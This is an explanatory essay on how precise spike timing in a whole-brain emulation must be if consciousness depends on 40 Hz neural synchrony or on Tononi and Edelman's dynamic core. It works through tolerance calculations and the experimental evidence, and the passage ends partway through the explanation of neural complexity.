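# How precisely a brain emulation must reproduce spike timing if consciousness depends on neural synchrony or a dynamic core

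## Spikes, rates and the levels of detail in a brain emulation

A brain emulation is a computer model that behaves as a brain does because it reproduces the processes inside the brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes emulation, which mimics the internal causal dynamics "at some suitable level of description", from simulation, which mimics only the outward results. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which level is suitable. Every emulation leaves out some detail, which may include the exact moment at which each neuron fires.

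Several theories of consciousness make that omission look risky. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990 that neurons firing together about 40 times a second underlie visual awareness. Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi later tied consciousness to a "dynamic core", a shifting cluster of neuron groups in the cortex and thalamus held together by fast two-way signalling. If either idea is right, anyone building or assessing an emulation has to ask how precise its timing must be.

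### Spikes, rhythms and synchrony

Most neurons signal by spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) gives the usual simplified account, in which a neuron adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold, then sends a spike down its output fibre to the synapses, the junctions where it triggers activity in other neurons. Spikes are much alike, so trains of spikes differ mainly in how many spikes they contain and when those spikes occur.

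The firing rate is the number of spikes per second, averaged over a time window or a group of neurons, and it means little without a stated window. A neuron that fires ten times in a second has a rate of 10 spikes per second over that second, whether the spikes are evenly spaced or all fall in the first 100 ms. Averaged over 100 ms windows, the evenly spaced spikes still give a rate of 10 per second, but the clustered spikes give 100 per second in the first window and zero in the rest.

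Neurons are synchronous if their spikes fall within a stated time window of each other more often than their firing rates predict. The comparison with firing rates is needed because neurons that fire rapidly often coincide by chance.

An oscillation is activity that rises and falls periodically, and its phase is the point it has reached in its cycle, measured in degrees. At 40 cycles per second (40 Hz), a cycle lasts 25 ms, so a one-millisecond shift changes the phase by about 14 degrees. Synchrony and oscillation often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Neurons can fire together once without any rhythm, and two brain areas can oscillate a steady quarter-cycle apart, so that their spikes rarely coincide. Such a stable phase relation is called coherence.

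The gamma band, earlier called "40 Hz", is rhythmic activity at roughly 30 to 90 cycles per second. *The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health*, a review of the field, notes that some definitions extend the upper limit to 150. It also warns that not every signal in the band is an oscillation, since tiny eye movements produce a non-periodic signal at gamma frequencies. Real gamma tends to come in brief bursts from small local circuits.

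One well-studied circuit produces gamma oscillations as follows. Activity builds up among excitatory neurons until many fire in a volley. The volley sets off inhibitory neurons, which silence the circuit until the inhibition wears off and the build-up starts again. The speed of this loop depends on the strength of the input and the delays at the synapses, so an emulation does not need gamma added separately. Sandberg and Bostrom made the general point that if coherent oscillations matter and arise from low-level properties of neurons, a correct and complete simulation of those properties will produce them. That is surely true, but a simulation that leaves out the synaptic delays is not complete in the relevant sense.

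### The same rates with different effects

Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, each firing 10 times a second, and fires whenever at least 15 input spikes arrive within 4 ms. Real neurons have thousands of inputs and less sharp thresholds, but this simplification makes the arithmetic easier.

Let the inputs first fire at random and independently. A 4 ms window then contains, on average,

100 × 10 × 0.004 = 4 spikes.

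Counts of independent random events follow the Poisson distribution. With a mean of 4 per window, 15 or more events occur in about 2 windows in 100,000, so the neuron almost never fires.

If the same inputs instead fire in 40 Hz volleys, with each input joining one cycle in four at random, every input still fires 40 × ¼ = 10 times a second. But each volley's spikes arrive within a single 4 ms window, so the neuron receives about 100 × ¼ = 25 spikes in that window. This number has a standard deviation of about 4.3 across cycles and falls below 15 only about once in 200 cycles, so the neuron fires on more than 99% of cycles, or nearly 40 times a second.

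An emulation that records only "10 spikes per second" for each input gets identical numbers in the two cases, so it must produce the same output for both and be wrong about at least one. The error comes more from averaging over a whole second than from using rates. Averaged over 4 ms instead, the total input swings between 0 and 25 spikes, which is enough to tell volleys from noise.

A timing tolerance is the largest shift in spike times that leaves the property of interest unchanged. In this example, it is a few milliseconds. If each volley is spread evenly over 10 ms, a 4 ms window inside it contains 10 spikes on average and reaches 15 only about 7% of the time. Each volley includes several overlapping windows, so the neuron will still fire sometimes, but no longer reliably. A neuron with a longer window or a lower threshold would have a larger tolerance.

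### The ladder of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain, from abstract modules down to quantum interactions, and observed that each has its own timescale and so its own time step. Five kinds of model matter for the question of timing.

| Kind of model | What it computes | What it keeps of timing |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-compartment neurons | The voltage in each of several segments of every neuron, from the flow of ions | Spike times, spike shape, and travel time within the neuron |
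| Point spiking neurons | One voltage per neuron, with a spike whenever it crosses a threshold | Spike times, to within the time step |
| Event-abstracted models | Discrete messages, such as "this unit has fired" | Order at most; the intervals between events drop out |
| Mean-field models | The average activity of a large group of neurons | Rhythms of the group, if the equations are fast enough; no individual spikes |
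| Plain rate models | One slowly changing firing rate per unit | Trends over the averaging window, often hundreds of milliseconds |

The first two are spiking emulations. The standard point neuron is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, in which the voltage adds up input, leaks away over time, and resets after each spike. It is popular because it needs little computation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, compared with several hundred to well over a thousand for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track the ion channels. Both models give every spike a time, and they typically run in short time steps. *Spark* (2026), which presents a software framework for spiking networks, reports tests at steps of 0.1 ms for integrate-and-fire neurons and 0.05 ms for Hodgkin–Huxley ones.

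Event-abstracted models are easily confused with event-driven computing. An event-driven simulator saves computation by updating a neuron only when a spike reaches it, but it can still keep the time of every spike to any desired precision. Intel's Loihi chips are event-driven, and *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes running a neural simulation of the worm *C. elegans* on one. An event-abstracted emulation discards the intervals between spikes, so a receiving unit gets the information that A fired before B but not whether the gap was 2 ms or 200 ms.

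Mean-field models contain no spikes, so on a strict reading of "synchrony" they have none. But a group's average activity can still rise and fall 40 times a second, and two such groups can hold a steady phase relation. The model omits which neurons took part in which cycle. A plain rate model that averages over 100 ms loses the rhythm as well, because its window covers four cycles.

### Where current emulations stand

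Zanichelli and colleagues grade the temporal resolution of brain models on four levels. Models at the lowest level have no concept of time, or only a coarse "before" and "after". The second level is slow relative to spiking, at hundreds of milliseconds or more. The third matches the timescale of neuronal spiking, and the fourth resolves microseconds or less, for processes inside the cell. On the companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, they say that an emulation must at minimum include roughly every neuron, accurate wiring, diverse cell types and neuron models at least as detailed as point neurons, and must operate at the timescale of spiking.

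By that standard, rate-coded and event-abstracted models are only simulations. This doesn't show that they cannot be conscious, because the standard is an engineering definition and its creators explicitly leave consciousness aside. It also doesn't specify how precise spike timing must be. "The timescale of spiking" could mean the duration of a spike, about 1 ms, or the interval between spikes, about 100 ms in a neuron firing 10 times a second. The gamma cycle lies between the two, so an emulation with timing errors of 20 ms might meet a lenient reading of the standard but lose gamma phase entirely.

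Neuroscience has no standard figure for how accurate modelled spiking must be. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain models, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019) that there is no "magical answer" to this question. Researchers choose a metric, fit the model to it, and then judge the model by the same metric, so they don't check anything the metric leaves out, which may include synchrony.

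Size is no longer the obstacle. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons with 100 trillion synapses, about the size of a human brain, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation gives every neuron spike times, but they are not those of any actual person's brain, because the team inferred the wiring statistically from brain scans, drew the delays and connection strengths from normal distributions, and held the synapses fixed. Feng and colleagues describe the firing in their healthy condition as asynchronous but stable, so a spiking emulation need not be synchronous. They also cite a more detailed simulation of a mouse cortex, with 9 million biophysical neurons.

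Smaller brains have better maps, but these maps contain little information about timing. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented the wiring of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, and within two weeks people online were showing off simulated flies that played video games. Mineault explains that such a map records how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong they are or how long a signal takes to cross them. The simplest fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, gives every neuron the same threshold, time constant and synaptic delay. Delays help to set the frequency of gamma oscillations in the circuits where gamma is best understood, so timing is probably among the least trustworthy features of these models.

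An emulation that behaves correctly still needs checking, because it can do so for reasons that have nothing to do with the animal. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked like a real fly.

The Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that a faithful emulation is three to eight years away for the fly and the zebrafish and a few decades away for a human. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Meanwhile, simpler models that need less computation remain in use, and builders will still be tempted to leave spikes out. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of mean-field methods,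 acknowledges that spiking models have become powerful but considers them too computationally demanding for repeated runs or for fitting to individual people.

### Marker, cause or constituent

Suppose that synchrony and consciousness do go together in human brains. That could be true in three quite different ways.

On a marker claim, synchrony only accompanies consciousness. Similarly, a refrigerator's hum is good evidence that it is running, but a silent refrigerator cools just as well. An emulation without synchrony would then lack a familiar sign of consciousness, which is a reason to look harder at what else has changed, but it would not follow that consciousness was missing.

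On a causal claim, synchrony helps to produce consciousness. The neuron with 100 inputs shows how it might, since synchronized volleys make it fire and scattered spikes do not. An emulation would need to reproduce this effect, but perhaps could do so without synchrony. A programmer who knew which volleys should trigger which neurons could write that in as a rule, and the emulation would then need no simultaneous spikes.

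On a constitutive claim, synchrony is part of what consciousness is, as hydrogen is part of what water is. If so, no other mechanism can replace it, and an emulation without synchrony is not conscious, however well it works.

Even the causal claim is unsettled, as there is not yet a definitive answer on whether gamma has a causal role in perception, according to *The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health*. It will also be hard to distinguish the causal claim from the constitutive one using recordings alone, because both predict that an intact brain would lose consciousness if it lost synchrony. The two claims differ only about a system in which something else performs the function of synchrony.

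A second distinction, between necessary and sufficient conditions, applies to all of these. A condition is necessary for consciousness if there is no consciousness without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees consciousness. An emulation can be ruled out only if it lacks a necessary condition. Neuroscientists, however, usually search for the neural correlate of consciousness, the minimal neural activity jointly *sufficient* for a given experience. Finding one would not show that nothing else could suffice. Synchrony might also be necessary for consciousness in a human brain, built as it is, without being necessary for every possible mind. Excluding rate-coded emulations requires the stronger claim that it is necessary for every possible mind. If synchrony were sufficient by itself, a bank of simple circuits pulsing in step would be conscious, which is hard to believe.

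On many views, a being's interests count for their own sake only if it is conscious, so an emulation's moral status may depend on how precisely it reproduces spike timing. A time step chosen to save money could then determine whether an emulation can suffer, or whether a person who pays for a copy of their brain gets a conscious successor. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, find no agreement on the moral status of an uploaded person, or on which capacity would confer it.

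Whoever has to choose or judge the timing of an emulation faces these decisions, in this order:

1. Work out what timing the 40 Hz proposals and the dynamic core each require.
2. Check whether gamma synchrony tracks what people consciously see, and whether it falls away in seizures, deep sleep and anaesthesia.
3. Decide whether some other mechanism, such as a programmed switch, could do the work of synchrony.
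4. Find out how precise the brain's own timing is, since an emulation hardly needs to be more exact than the original.
5. Choose between spiking, mean-field and rate models.
6. Set the time step and the rules for delivering spikes.
7. Decide whether spikes must coincide in real time or only in the emulation's simulated time.
8. Test the choice against the case of a brain whose neurons give way to artificial ones, one at a time.

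## Reading the requirement off the 40 Hz proposals

The 40 Hz proposals began as an answer to a puzzle about vision. When a red ball rolls past, neurons in one area of the visual cortex respond to its colour, others elsewhere to its motion, and still others to its shape. Nobody has found a single area whose neurons correspond to everything a person sees, yet the person sees one ball. In *Binding and Consciousness*, Revonsuo and Newman (1999) define the binding problem as the question of how the distributed activities of the nervous system bring about the unity of conscious perception. They argue that the core of the problem was already present in the work of Immanuel Kant, who called the mind's activity of relating its experiences to one another "synthesis".

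### Timing as a tag

The puzzle is hardest when a person sees two objects at once, such as a red circle and a green square. The neurons for red, green, circle and square all fire rapidly. If the colours swap, the same four groups of neurons fire at the same rates, so anything downstream that receives only the rates cannot distinguish the two scenes.

A brain could avoid this by keeping a dedicated neuron for every combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Representing 20 colours, 50 shapes, 10 directions of motion and 100 positions separately takes 180 kinds of neuron, while representing every combination of them would take a million.

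In 1981 the theorist Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that synchrony instead signals which features belong together. The neurons for "red" and "circle" fire together, and the neurons for "green" and "square" fire together at a different moment. Firing rates still represent the features themselves.

Such a tag is useful only if something in the brain can respond to it. Von der Malsburg postulated synapses that strengthen within a fraction of a second when the neurons on both sides are active together. Nobody had observed such synapses when Crick and Koch published *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990), but they thought the synapses would have great theoretical advantages. Spike timing must also be more precise when more objects share a cycle. If two objects share a 25 ms cycle, each has 12.5 ms, and a spike can stray by about 6 ms before it falls among the other object's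 spikes. With four objects, the margin is about 3 ms. Crick and Koch thought a limit on how many distinct oscillations can coexist might explain why people can attend to so few things at a time.

Von der Malsburg himself has since described the brain's code in other terms. His central claim in *Concerning the Neuronal Code* (2018) is that the code consists of "structured net fragments", which the network forms by organizing itself.

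### The cat recordings of 1989

The idea had little physiological support until Wolf Singer's laboratory in Frankfurt recorded from the visual cortex of cats. In *Stimulus-specific neuronal oscillations in orientation columns of cat visual cortex*, Gray and Singer moved bars of light across the receptive fields of small clusters of neurons (the patches of the visual scene to which the neurons respond). When the bar had the right orientation, the neurons' probability of firing rose and fell about 40 times a second, in step with the local field potential, a voltage in the surrounding tissue that mostly reflects currents at many synapses.

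Later in 1989 the same laboratory recorded from two sites at once. *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* (Ahmed and Cash, 2013) recounts that the sites were 2 to 7 mm apart and that their neurons could fire together with almost no lag, even when their receptive fields did not overlap. The synchrony depended on what the cat was shown. A single long bar crossing both receptive fields produced the most, two short bars moving in the same direction produced less, and two bars moving in opposite directions produced none that the team could detect. Since the neurons were responding to a bar in every case, the difference seemed to reflect whether they were responding to parts of one object.

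Crick and Koch highlighted two sites 7 mm apart where activity oscillated at about 50 Hz and was more closely correlated when one bar moved past than when two did. They acknowledged that most of the cats were under light anaesthesia, so nobody knew what they were aware of, though alert cats showed similar oscillations. They also noted that only some of the active neurons took part in the oscillations.

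The "almost no lag" in these recordings is an average, so it doesn't show how closely individual spikes coincided. If neuron A fires 5 ms before neuron B on half the cycles and 5 ms after it on the other half, the average lag is zero even though the two never fire at the same instant. The early electrodes also picked up small clusters of cells, which could be synchronous as groups without any given pair of neurons firing together reliably. Singer's laboratory partly addressed this second problem in 1995 by repeating the comparison with single neurons. It again found synchrony for one long bar and little or none for two separate ones.

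### From attention to awareness in Crick and Koch

Crick and Koch turned a hypothesis about vision into one about consciousness. They started with attention, suggesting that the brain keeps a map of how conspicuous each location is, and that the most conspicuous location wins a competition and suppresses the rest. Attention then moves to another location, perhaps every 60 ms.

Next, feedback to the visual areas, possibly from the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, starts or aligns oscillations in the neurons that respond to the chosen object. Crick and Koch put these oscillations at 40 to 70 Hz and called them "semi-synchronous". The oscillations join features together but add no other information.

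The synchronized neurons then activate working memory, which holds a few items for some seconds, and what reaches it in this way is what the person is aware of. The authors gave one mechanical reason to expect this activation, which is that spikes have an extra effect when they arrive together, but they admitted that the idea of 40 Hz oscillations switching on working memory had "no experimental support".

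If attention moves in 60 ms, which is 2.4 cycles at 40 Hz, the neurons have to synchronize within a cycle or two. Crick and Koch cited a mathematical analysis in which oscillators synchronize very quickly through a central feedback unit but slowly through long chains of neurons. An emulation with the wrong delays in its feedback loops could therefore produce normal gamma oscillations in each area and still fail to synchronize the areas quickly enough.

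The paper gives no coincidence window in milliseconds, but it hints that the window is loose. It treats correlated firing as the requirement and oscillation as the easiest way to get it. It also notes that computers rely on precisely detailed pulse-coded messages and that much evidence suggests the brain does not. The natural reading is that most of the spikes must fall in the same part of the cycle. If that part is a quarter of the cycle, the window is about 6 ms at 40 Hz and 3.6 ms at 70 Hz.

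Crick and Koch also exempted a good deal of experience from the requirement. On their account, synchrony binds only novel combinations of features. Connections laid down by genes, early development or long practice bind the others, such as the strokes of a familiar letter. Crick and Koch also tentatively proposed a very brief and very rich "fleeting awareness" that does not involve this kind of binding. So even if their 1990 theory is right, an emulation without synchrony might keep fleeting awareness and lose only the attended kind. That would be a severe loss, but it would not have the same implications for moral status as having no experience.

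### Engel and Singer's millisecond

In *Temporal binding and the neural correlates of sensory awareness* (2001), Andreas Engel and Singer suggested that consciousness may depend on much finer timing, with synchrony precise to the order of a millisecond. They also assigned this synchrony a role in arousal, perceptual integration, attention and working memory.

Engel (1998) makes the fullest argument in *Time, Assemblies, and Consciousness*. In this account, too, firing rates signal features and synchrony signals which features go together. Other neurons pick out the precisely synchronized spikes because they are sensitive to coincidence. Engel adds that binding can in principle use the very first spikes of a response. If so, the timing requirement does not depend on a rhythm, which takes at least a couple of cycles to establish. An emulation could then reproduce gamma phase accurately and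 still get the first spikes wrong.

Engel's best evidence against relying on firing rates comes from cats with a squint. A cat that always fixates with one eye may develop amblyopia in the other, which then sees less sharply and has trouble with details that have other contours nearby. Pieter Roelfsema and colleagues found in 1994 that neurons driven by the weak eye fired in much looser synchrony than neurons driven by the good eye, while their average firing rates were indistinguishable. An emulation of that patch of cortex that reproduced only average rates would lose this difference. The result is still a correlation, because the squint might have altered the connections in a way that impairs both vision and synchrony, without the loss of synchrony itself harming vision.

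Engel acknowledged that nobody had definitive evidence that the brain uses synchrony for binding. He also disagreed with Crick and Koch, whom he read as assuming that synchronized oscillation is sufficient for awareness. He thought the data suggested at most that it is necessary. *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* (1999), his group's reply to its commentators, likewise says that synchrony "may be one of the necessary conditions" for awareness. For someone building an emulation, the claim that synchrony is necessary is more worrying than the claim that it is sufficient, because only the first implies that an emulation without synchrony would lack awareness.

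### Llinás and the thalamic loops

Rodolfo Llinás, a neuroscientist at New York University, looked for the source of the rhythm in the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex. On his account, the thalamus and cortex resonate near 40 Hz through two sets of loops. The specific loops run through the thalamic nuclei for vision, hearing and the other senses, and supply the content of experience. The non-specific loops run through nuclei that project widely across the cortex, and supply a context that joins the separate pieces of content. A cortical neuron responds strongly when input from both sets of loops reaches it at the same time.

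Llinás's evidence on temporal binding came from an experiment with pairs of clicks, which he reported in 1994 with Marc Joliot and Urs Ribary. When the clicks came less than about 12 to 15 ms apart, listeners heard one click, and magnetic recordings from their heads showed a single 40 Hz response. At longer gaps, they heard two clicks and a second response appeared. The researchers concluded that the brain groups events into discrete intervals, each about half a gamma cycle long.

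The experiment varied the gap between two sounds, so it doesn't show that spike timing can be off by 12 ms. The brain might need much finer timing among its own neurons to keep two sounds 15 ms apart distinct. The match between hearing and the magnetic response also doesn't establish that the rhythm sets the limit, since anything that merged the clicks earlier in the auditory pathway would merge the responses too.

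Llinás and Ribary also found that the 40 Hz activity swept from the front of the head to the back in 12 to 13 ms, or about half a cycle. On this picture, neurons at the front and back of the brain are regularly out of phase, so an emulation would have to keep the pattern of delays between areas constant rather than make every area fire at the same instant.

The cat recordings fit Llinás's account imperfectly. Gray and Singer found no sign of the oscillations in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the visual nucleus of the thalamus and so part of a specific loop. They inferred that the rhythm arises within the cortex, but the cats were under anaesthesia, which may suppress thalamic activity. Revonsuo and Newman doubted that the theories conflict, since each gives a role to connections within the cortex and to connections with the thalamus.

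### The proposals as specifications

Few of these authors stated a tolerance, so several of the windows below are inferences from what synchrony has to do in each theory.

| Proposal | Which cells | Frequency | Window | What must align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Malsburg | Neurons for features of one object | None required | Short enough to keep objects apart: about 3 to 6 ms if they share a 25 ms cycle | Spikes of one group, apart from those of other groups |
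| Crick and Koch | Some of the cortical neurons responding to an attended object | 40 to 70 Hz | A fraction of a cycle, roughly 4 to 6 ms | Phase of the group |
| Engel and Singer | Neurons responding to one object, across areas and hemispheres | Gamma, but the first spikes may be enough | About a millisecond | Individual spikes |
| Llinás | Thalamic and cortical neurons in both sets of loops | Near 40 Hz | Not stated for spikes; 12 to 15 ms for events | Phase, including fixed delays between areas |

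The difference between aligning a group's phase and aligning individual spikes has a large effect on the tolerance. Suppose an emulation shifts every spike by a random error, independent for each neuron, that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The errors blur the group's rhythm, and a rhythm of frequency *f* keeps this fraction of its original strength:

exp(−2π²*f*²σ²).

A simple measure for individual spikes is how often two that were exactly simultaneous remain within 2 ms of each other. The timing error shifts both spikes, so the standard deviation of the gap between them is σ times the square root of 2.

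| Error in each spike (σ) | Strength left in a 40 Hz rhythm | Strength left in a 70 Hz rhythm | Simultaneous pairs still within 2 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 97% | 91% | 84% |
| 3 ms | 75% | 42% | 36% |
| 5 ms | 45% | 9% | 22% |

An error of 3 ms preserves most of a 40 Hz rhythm but separates nearly two thirds of the coincident pairs. An emulation with errors of that size could meet Crick and Koch's requirement at the lower end of their range but fall far short of Engel and Singer's. Errors that all neurons share don't matter on any of these accounts. If every spike in the emulation comes 20 ms late, synchrony and phase relations are unchanged.

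A plain rate model that averages over 100 ms meets none of the four specifications. A mean-field model with fast enough equations may meet Crick and Koch's specification and Llinás's, but it cannot meet Engel and Singer's. In an event-abstracted emulation, the programmer could attach the tag to each message as an explicit label, such as "object 2". This label might be enough if the claim about synchrony is causal, but not if it is constitutive.

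### Does synchrony bind?

None of this would matter if the brain did not use synchrony for binding. In the best-known critique, published in 1999, Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon raised several objections. They pointed out that the theory describes how the brain might mark features as belonging together, but not how it works out which ones do. The brain has to identify the neurons responding to the red circle before it can synchronize them, and that is most of the problem. They also argued that grouping depends on higher areas, since damage to the parietal lobe can leave people unable to match colours with shapes, whereas most of the evidence for synchrony came from early visual areas.

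They also doubted that a cortical neuron could detect a synchronized volley within its normal input. In the simplified neuron with 100 inputs described earlier, a volley of 25 spikes stood out because only about 4 spikes arrived by chance in each 4 ms window. With 3,000 inputs at the same 10 spikes per second, which is more realistic, about 120 spikes arrive by chance in each window, with a standard deviation of about 11. A volley of 25 extra spikes then exceeds the average by little more than two standard deviations, and chance alone produces an excess that large a few times a second. The tag would therefore be harder to use, but it isn't ruled out, because larger volleys would still stand out and real inputs differ in strength and position.

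Two experiments on monkeys tested the theory more directly. Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner (2003) used moving plaids, patterns made from two overlapping sets of stripes. Small changes in brightness where the stripes cross determine whether an observer sees a single surface moving one way or two transparent surfaces sliding over each other. If synchrony binds, neurons that respond to the two sets of stripes should fire more synchronously when the plaid looks like one surface. Thiele and Stoner recorded in area MT, which is specialized for motion, and found significantly less synchrony in that case. The neurons' direction tuning, which depends on firing rates, did change with the kind of plaid.

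Roelfsema, who had led the squint study, returned to the question in 2004 with Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse. They trained monkeys to pick out the segments of one curve when another curve was also present, and recorded from the primary visual cortex. Synchrony on the scale of milliseconds was unrelated to whether two neurons were responding to the same curve. Grouping did affect a slower correlation, which a rate-coded emulation could preserve. The firing rates of neurons responding to the same curve tended to rise and fall together from trial to trial, mostly because the monkey's attention fluctuated.

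Ahmed and Cash also point out that when a large stimulus contains several contrasts, different parts of the primary visual cortex oscillate at different gamma frequencies. If one part of an object drives neurons at 40 Hz and another at 45 Hz, the two groups go from exactly in phase to half a cycle apart in 100 ms, so no stable phase could tag them as parts of one object.

The plaid evidence conflicts, because Singer's own laboratory had reported in 2000 that neurons in cats do synchronize when the contours of a plaid belong to the same surface. Crick and Koch's distinction between novel and practised binding could also reconcile the 2004 result with binding by synchrony, because the monkeys had trained extensively on curves and might no longer have needed synchrony as a temporary tag. Singer and his colleagues have mostly replied with a broader claim, that synchrony occurs throughout the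 cortex and probably serves several functions besides binding features at early stages of vision. Singer answers the complaint that oscillations are too changeable to be useful by arguing that changeable dynamics can be an advantage.

That may well be right, but it makes the theory less useful as a specification. If synchrony has many functions, a brain might still need it even if it fails one test, and success in another test would not show how precise spike timing must be for consciousness. Singer acknowledged in *The Ongoing Search for the Neuronal Correlate of Consciousness* (2015) that most of the evidence linking neuronal responses to behaviour was still correlative, which makes it hard to separate causes from by-products. The monkey recordings are the best available tests of the strict millisecond version of binding, and they count against it.

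A prior question is whether consciousness needs this kind of binding. Revonsuo and Newman report that the neuroscientists Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels rejected the requirement. In their view, separate visual systems each produce a small consciousness, for example of colour or motion, and none of these needs large-scale coherence.

### What is left after 2003

By 2003 Crick and Koch no longer thought that synchronized firing, including 40 Hz oscillations, was sufficient for consciousness. They proposed instead that coalitions, groups of neurons that excite one another, compete with other coalitions. In their account, the winning coalition sustains itself for a while, and its activity represents what the person is conscious of. An object's features are bound together because the neurons representing them are in the same coalition, so binding needs no separate tag.

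Crick and Koch still gave synchrony a smaller role in helping a young coalition win. The extra effect of synchronized spikes could decide a close competition. They thought synchrony might be absent when there was nothing to compete with, as with a single bar in an empty field, and that an established coalition might not need it. The single-bar example fits poorly with the 1989 cat experiments, in which a single bar produced the strongest synchrony.

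For the most part, the weaker role requires the same precision, because the tolerance depends on how the receiving neurons add up their inputs. If the earlier neuron, which fires when 15 spikes arrive within 4 ms, receives a volley of 25 spikes scattered by errors of 1 ms, about 24 of them still arrive within the central 4 ms. With errors of 2 ms, about 17 do, and the neuron usually fires. With errors of 3 ms, only about 12 do, and it often fails to fire. A neuron that added up its inputs over 10 ms would tolerate errors two and a half times as large. So even in the weaker role, timing errors between neurons that project to the same target can be no more than a few milliseconds. Crick and Koch even allowed that the earliest spike to arrive might sometimes have the advantage, in which case the order of spikes a millisecond or two apart could matter.

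The consequences of missing the tolerance are much milder, though. Poor timing would matter while coalitions were forming, and mainly when the rivals were otherwise evenly matched, since a coalition with many more active neurons or much higher firing rates would win anyway. In a close contest the wrong coalition might win, and the emulation would then be conscious of something different from what the original brain would have seen. That loss of fidelity matters a great deal to someone who hopes to survive as the emulation, but it gives no reason to think the emulation would not be conscious.

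A rate-coded emulation might even preserve whatever distinguishes the winner. Crick and Koch left that open, listing synchronized firing and bursts as candidates, but also a sustained high firing rate or activity in a special type of neuron.

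## Reading the requirement off the dynamic core

Crick and Koch's coalitions of 2003 resemble an earlier proposal by Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman, published in *Consciousness and complexity* (1998). The 40 Hz proposals started from the binding of colour to shape, whereas Tononi and Edelman started from two features of experience as a whole. Each experience is unified, so that nobody sees the left half of a scene independently of the right half. Each is also one of an enormous number that the person could have had instead. They inferred that the neural process behind consciousness must be both integrated and differentiated, and they called this process the dynamic core.

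Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and complexity*, a review that borrows the 1998 title, restate the hypothesis in two clauses:

- **Integration:** a group of neurons contributes directly to conscious experience only if it belongs to a distributed functional cluster that becomes highly integrated within hundreds of milliseconds.
- **Differentiation:** that cluster must be capable of a large repertoire of activity patterns, as shown by high values of complexity.

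Neither clause mentions synchrony or a frequency. Both state necessary conditions, so an emulation that failed either one would not be conscious if the hypothesis holds for all minds. But the hypothesis is about groups of neurons, and it may not extend to anything else.

The theory links synchrony to the core through reentry, the continuous two-way signalling between brain areas that is supposed to integrate the cluster. Edelman distinguished reentry from ordinary feedback because it runs over many parallel paths. Closer To Truth's *Edelman's Neural Darwinism and Reentrant Neural Circuitry* quotes his view that, as a result, "synchronously active circuits across widely distributed brain areas are selectively favored". On this account, synchrony helps cause the core to form, but the core itself consists in integration and differentiation.

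### Functional clusters

Tononi, McIntosh and colleagues (1998), in *Functional Clustering*, define a functional cluster as a set of elements that interact much more strongly among themselves than with the rest of the system. Their measure uses entropy, H, the uncertainty about a system's state in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. For a set of elements S,

integration I(S) = (sum of the entropies of the single elements) − H(S)

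mutual information MI(S; rest) = H(S) + H(rest) − H(whole system)

cluster index = I(S) / MI(S; rest).

Integration measures how far the elements of the set are from being independent, and mutual information measures the statistical dependence between the set and its surroundings. Once the index is corrected for the size of the set, a value near 1 means the set has no boundary, and a much higher value means it forms a cluster.

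Their worked example has six units that are each either on or off. Units 1 and 2 behave like independent coin flips, and unit 3 is on when exactly one of them is on (exclusive or, XOR). Units 4, 5 and 6 repeat the arrangement. Each unit has 1 bit of entropy, but each trio has only 2 bits jointly, so its integration is 1 bit. The trios share no information with each other, so the index's denominator is zero and the index is infinite. Yet no two of the six units are correlated. For example, knowing the state of unit 1 alone doesn't help predict unit 3.

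If an emulation replaced units 3 and 6 with independent coin flips, both clusters would disappear, but every unit would still be on half the time and every pair would still be uncorrelated. A team that tested the emulation by comparing only firing rates and pairwise correlations would therefore find a perfect match.

Tononi and colleagues also point to cases in which neurons remain active but their interaction changes. When experimenters cut cats' corpus callosum, the fibre bundle joining the two hemispheres, visual stimuli still activated neurons on both sides but no longer synchronized them normally. As with the squinting cats, measuring firing rates alone would not reveal the difference.

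Whether a group of brain regions counts as a cluster depends partly on the time window. Over a long enough period, almost every part of the brain influences almost every other. Over a few hundred milliseconds, which Tononi and colleagues call the cognitively crucial timescale, only some regions interact fast and strongly enough to stand out from the rest. Tononi and colleagues had no data at that resolution. They tried the method on PET scans of people with schizophrenia and healthy controls, and analysed variation between people and tasks rather than from moment to moment in a single brain. The PET results show that the index can be computed on real data, but they don't support the figure of a few hundred milliseconds.

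### Neural complexity in four units

The measure behind the differentiation clause is older. Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman introduced neural complexity in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). To compute it for a system X of *n* units, take every subset of *k* units, find its mutual information with the rest of the system, and average over the subsets. Then add up these averages for every size from one unit to half the system:

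C_N(X) = Σ ⟨MI(Xᵏ; X − Xᵏ)⟩, for *k* = 1 to *n*/2.

The angle brackets stand for the average over subsets of size *k*. The sum stops at half the system because every larger subset is what remains of the system when a smaller one is removed.

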